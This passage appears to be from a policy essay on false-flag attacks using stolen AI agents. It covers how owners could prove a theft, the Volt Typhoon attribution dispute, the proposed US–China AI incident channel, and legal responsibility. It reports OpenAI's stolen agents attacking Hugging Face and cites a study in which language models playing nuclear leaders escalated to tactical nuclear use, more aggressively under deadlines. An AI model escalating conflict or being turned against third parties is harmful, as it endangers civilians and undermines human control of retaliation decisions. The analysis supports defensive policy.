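Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that somebody has robbed the owner, and that a robbed owner would report the theft half the time. If an owner that had lost nothing would falsely report a theft 25 percent of the time, only a third of reports would be true. If outside inspectors then accepted every true report and exposed 80 percent of the false ones, about 71 percent of the reports that passed inspection would be true.

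Inspectors would need to see access logs, traces of the intrusion and any messages from the thief. OpenAI allowed this kind of outside check after the attack on Hugging Face. A military would be much more reluctant, since the same records would reveal its targets and methods. It might accept inspectors from a neutral country, but the rival would also have to trust that country.

An announcement is also more believable if it comes during a calm period and requires the owner to give something up. An owner that shuts down its remaining copies of the agent, or gives the rival a tool for detecting them, loses a weapon it would need for its own attack. A guilty owner could secretly keep a few copies, but giving the rival a working detection tool would still weaken any attack that used them.

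An owner that wants to avoid publicity could deposit a sealed and dated notice of the theft with a neutral government, to be opened only after an attack. This would prove that the owner had not invented the story afterwards. The notice would not discourage the instigator, who would not know about it. A dishonest owner might also deposit notices routinely in case it needed one, so the neutral government would have to disclose how many it held.

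### China's claim about Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft and the governments of the United States and four of its allies accused a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Microsoft called Volt Typhoon, of breaking into American critical infrastructure. US agencies later said the group was preparing to disrupt the infrastructure during a crisis. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center responded with three reports in 2024. In April it linked the intrusions to a ransomware gang and accused American agencies of exaggerating the threat to get more money. By October it was calling Volt Typhoon an American false flag.

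The centre's October report cited Marble, a CIA program whose code WikiLeaks had published in 2017. Marble hides text inside software, and its code includes examples in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Arabic and Persian. This suggests that the CIA could make its software look foreign, but not that it did so in this case. Volt Typhoon also used very little malicious software of its own and relied mainly on tools already installed on its victims' computers, so forged text could not account for much of the evidence against China.

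The false-flag claim came more than a year after the first accusation, replaced a different explanation, and gave outsiders little they could check against the intrusions themselves. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, Chinese officials at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024 made remarks that the Americans took as an indirect admission. If the Americans understood them correctly, China was behind the intrusions and the false-flag claim was an excuse.

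If China had been innocent, it would also have found that hard to prove. The intruders sent much of their traffic through hacked home and office routers, many of them in the United States. China would have had no records of the operation to show. It could have let outsiders question the people it was accused of employing, but no major power is likely to open its intelligence services to a hostile one to support a denial.

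### Time to check

A rival that retaliates automatically gives the owner no chance to respond. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, told *Wired* in 2014 about a programme called MonsterMind, which he said could retaliate against cyberattacks without a human decision. He objected that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might then strike back at a Russian hospital. The agency did not confirm his account.

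Governments can also save time by authorising commanders to retaliate without asking civilian leaders, a practice known as pre-delegation. Baliga and his co-authors report that the United States has delegated many decisions about cyber retaliation to the head of its Cyber Command, with little need to consult other agencies. A human commander can notice something odd in the evidence, but may have little reason to look for a third party if the orders prioritise speed.

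Delaying retaliation gives investigators time to clear an innocent owner. If they have a 20 percent chance of doing so each day, they will have cleared the owner 49 percent of the time after three days and 79 percent after a week. The attack on Hugging Face took about a week to trace, under good conditions.

While it waits, the rival can disconnect its power stations from outside networks, block the agent and prepare its forces for defense. It has to weigh the risk that a guilty owner may use the time to attack again or destroy evidence. But the threat of retaliation a week later can still deter an owner that believes it will come.

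Public accusations make waiting harder, because a government that has named a culprit looks weak if it does nothing. Edwards and colleagues point out that when Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, the Syrian government did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. A government can't hide a blackout that has killed hospital patients, but it can withhold its suspect's name while it investigates.

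Governments may ask AI systems for advice during a crisis, and those systems may not recommend waiting. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the 21 games. One of the models, GPT-5.2, was fairly restrained in games without a deadline but much more aggressive in games with one. The simulation sometimes made a move more severe than the model had chosen, so the opponent had to interpret an unintended escalation.

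Payne's games tested how models handled ambiguity about what an opponent meant, but not about who had attacked. They had only two players, so the models never had to consider a third party or detect planted evidence. The results are a reason to worry about AI advice under time pressure, but they can't be used to estimate how often a model would blame the wrong party for a false-flag attack.

The United States and China have reportedly agreed on one limit to automatic retaliation. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written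 statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored.

Even if both governments kept to a requirement for human approval, a person could approve a strike within seconds of a computer recommending it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless there were clear limits. A minimum time for investigation would help an innocent owner more than the approval requirement would.

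### The US–China incident channel

Washington and Beijing are also planning a channel that could carry a warning about a stolen agent, much as the 1963 hotline carried reassurances about military movements. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes their nearly identical announcements.

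The quoted announcements do not define an incident. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model and who would be at each end of the line. If it does not cover theft, an owner whose agent has disappeared will have no duty to report the loss until somebody uses the agent. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

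Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on what the two sides should report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources would probably be enough to warrant a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. That threshold would exclude a theft that had not yet hurt anyone, even though a warning would help most at that stage.

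Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. A government that found another country's agent in its power grid might not know which it had found, so the channel would have to accept reports before anyone had classified them. Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. Even then, a government could not pass on information about an incident until the company discovered it, and OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

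The governments seem to have left these details for later. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short and that the next meeting would take up specific problems. It calls for the two sides to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a government fails to report.

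China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the US had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade negotiations in the US (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). Bessent said in November that the next round would include a direct alert channel for serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

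When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Taiwanese outlet UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month. There is no public confirmation that it took place or that the incident channel is working.

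Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng head the first AI dialogue, according to UDN. Both men mainly deal with economic policy. The two militaries discuss crisis communication separately, most recently in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). If a captured agent caused a blackout, the officials who received the owner's explanation might not be the ones deciding whether to retaliate. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. Practising together would be one way to find gaps in communication like this one.

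A guilty owner could use a working channel to deny an attack just as quickly as an innocent one could. The channel would help mainly by letting investigators compare evidence, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did when they matched stolen credentials. It would connect only two countries, but the owner and rival in a catalytic war could be any pair.

### Who answers for a stolen agent?

A rival could hold owners responsible for everything their agents do, even after the agents are stolen. Or it could blame an owner only for ordering an attack or for carelessly letting someone else carry it out. International law is closer to the second approach. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is generally responsible for what its officials and armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. It is usually responsible for what private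 groups do only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

The articles do not mention AI agents. By analogy, a state would probably be responsible for a military agent that went beyond its orders, but not for a stolen copy that a thief was running.

The *Tallinn Manual* sets out legal experts' views on how international law applies to cyber operations. It is not binding, but it covers similar situations. The first edition (2013) treats an attack from a government's computers as a sign that the government was involved, but not as sufficient proof. The second edition (2017) adds that a state must take feasible steps to stop seriously harmful operations that it knows others are running from its territory or from systems under its control. If somebody hijacked a state's agent for such an operation, the state would therefore have to do what it could to stop the agent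 once it found out.

An owner may also have a duty to warn. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers in the Corfu Channel and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court refused to infer this knowledge from Albania's control of the waters alone. If similar reasoning applied to AI agents, an owner that knew its agent had been stolen and warned no one could be partly to blame for the attack that followed.

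Legal rulings usually come too late to prevent retaliation. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit an American-flagged tanker near Kuwait. The United States blamed Iran and destroyed Iranian oil platforms three days later. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile.

Some governments have preferred a stricter rule. In 2008 the militant group Islamic Jihad fired rockets at Israel from Gaza, which Hamas governed. Edwards and his co-authors quote Israel's warning that Hamas was "accountable for every active aggression against Israel". In their model, this warning gave Hamas a reason to restrain Islamic Jihad if Hamas had more to lose from Israeli retaliation than to gain from the rockets. They wrote in 2017 that Hamas had usually restrained the group.

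Hamas could send its own men to stop a rocket crew in Gaza. An owner has no such control over a copy of its agent on an instigator's servers abroad, so a strict rule can influence the owner only before the theft, by encouraging it to guard its weights and keys more carefully. But under the same rule, an instigator could count on the rival to punish the owner for whatever the stolen agent did, even if everybody knew about the theft.

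Suppose an instigator that steals an agent can use it to provoke retaliation 80 percent of the time if the rival doesn't know about the theft or doesn't care. Under the strict rule, the rival disregards theft, so that rate applies to every theft. Under a rule based on fault, suppose half of all thefts come to light in time and the rival then holds back, which lowers the rate of mistaken retaliation to 40 percent. The strict rule therefore reduces mistaken retaliation only if it makes owners careful enough to prevent more than half of the thefts that would happen under the fault rule.

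The same problem arises with territory. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake proposed holding governments responsible for any cyberattack that comes from their territory. Baliga and his co-authors object that location can be weak evidence of who is behind an attack. When investigators uncovered GhostNet, a spying operation run from China, in 2009, they considered the possibility that another state might have been operating inside China to mislead observers. In that case, a strict rule would have held China responsible, as the other state intended.

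A rival could demand compensation even if the owner was not at fault, but require proof that the owner ordered the attack before using force. Space law sets a precedent by making a state pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, regardless of fault. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million Canadian dollars towards the clean-up. If owners had to pay for blackouts that their stolen agents caused, they would have a strong reason to guard the agents, and an instigator that wanted a war would bring about only a compensation claim against the owner. Such a claim might still damage relations, and a poor country could not pay for a large disaster.

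### Deciding in advance

A government will be under pressure if it makes these choices after an attack, so it may do better to commit beforehand. Baliga and colleagues examine a defender that can do this, for example by publishing a military doctrine and penalising commanders who break it. They find that every potential attacker then attacks less often, or at least no more often. The defender retaliates more after some kinds of evidence, but it may do best to retaliate less when the evidence is ambiguous.

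Their example has one potential attacker, which gets a chance to attack half the time. The defender may see nothing, ambiguous evidence or strong evidence. Ambiguous evidence appears a third of the time whether or not there has been an attack. Strong evidence appears half the time after an attack and a sixth of the time without one. The table shows what the defender does in each case and how the attacker responds.

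| | Decides after the event | Commits in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retaliation after ambiguous evidence | 50 percent | Never |
| Retaliation after strong evidence | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| Overall chance of an attack | 50 percent | 25 percent |
| Chance of retaliation when there was no attack | 25 percent | 12.5 percent |

The defender loses no deterrence by ignoring the ambiguous evidence. This evidence is equally common with and without an attack, so retaliating after it doesn't make attacking any riskier. Only retaliation after strong evidence deters an attack. Once the defender relies on that, attacks become rarer, so ambiguous evidence is more likely to be a false alarm.

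The same reasoning applies to an agent that somebody may have stolen. If the agent's familiar behaviour would appear about as often in an instigator's attack as in one by the owner, punishing the owner whenever that behaviour appears does little to deter the owner. The rival could announce that it will not use force on the basis of the agent's identity alone, but will certainly do so if it finds evidence that the owner ordered the attack, such as an intercepted message from the owner's military. This would protect an innocent owner and make a stolen copy less useful to an instigator.

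A guilty owner would welcome the first half of that policy and try to hide its orders, so the second half would deter no one unless the rival had good intelligence. An instigator might respond by forging orders instead of relying on the agent. The model covers only attackers that fear retaliation, so the result doesn't show how well such a policy would work against an instigator. The rival's leaders would also have to keep their promise while the public demanded revenge for the people who died in the blackout.
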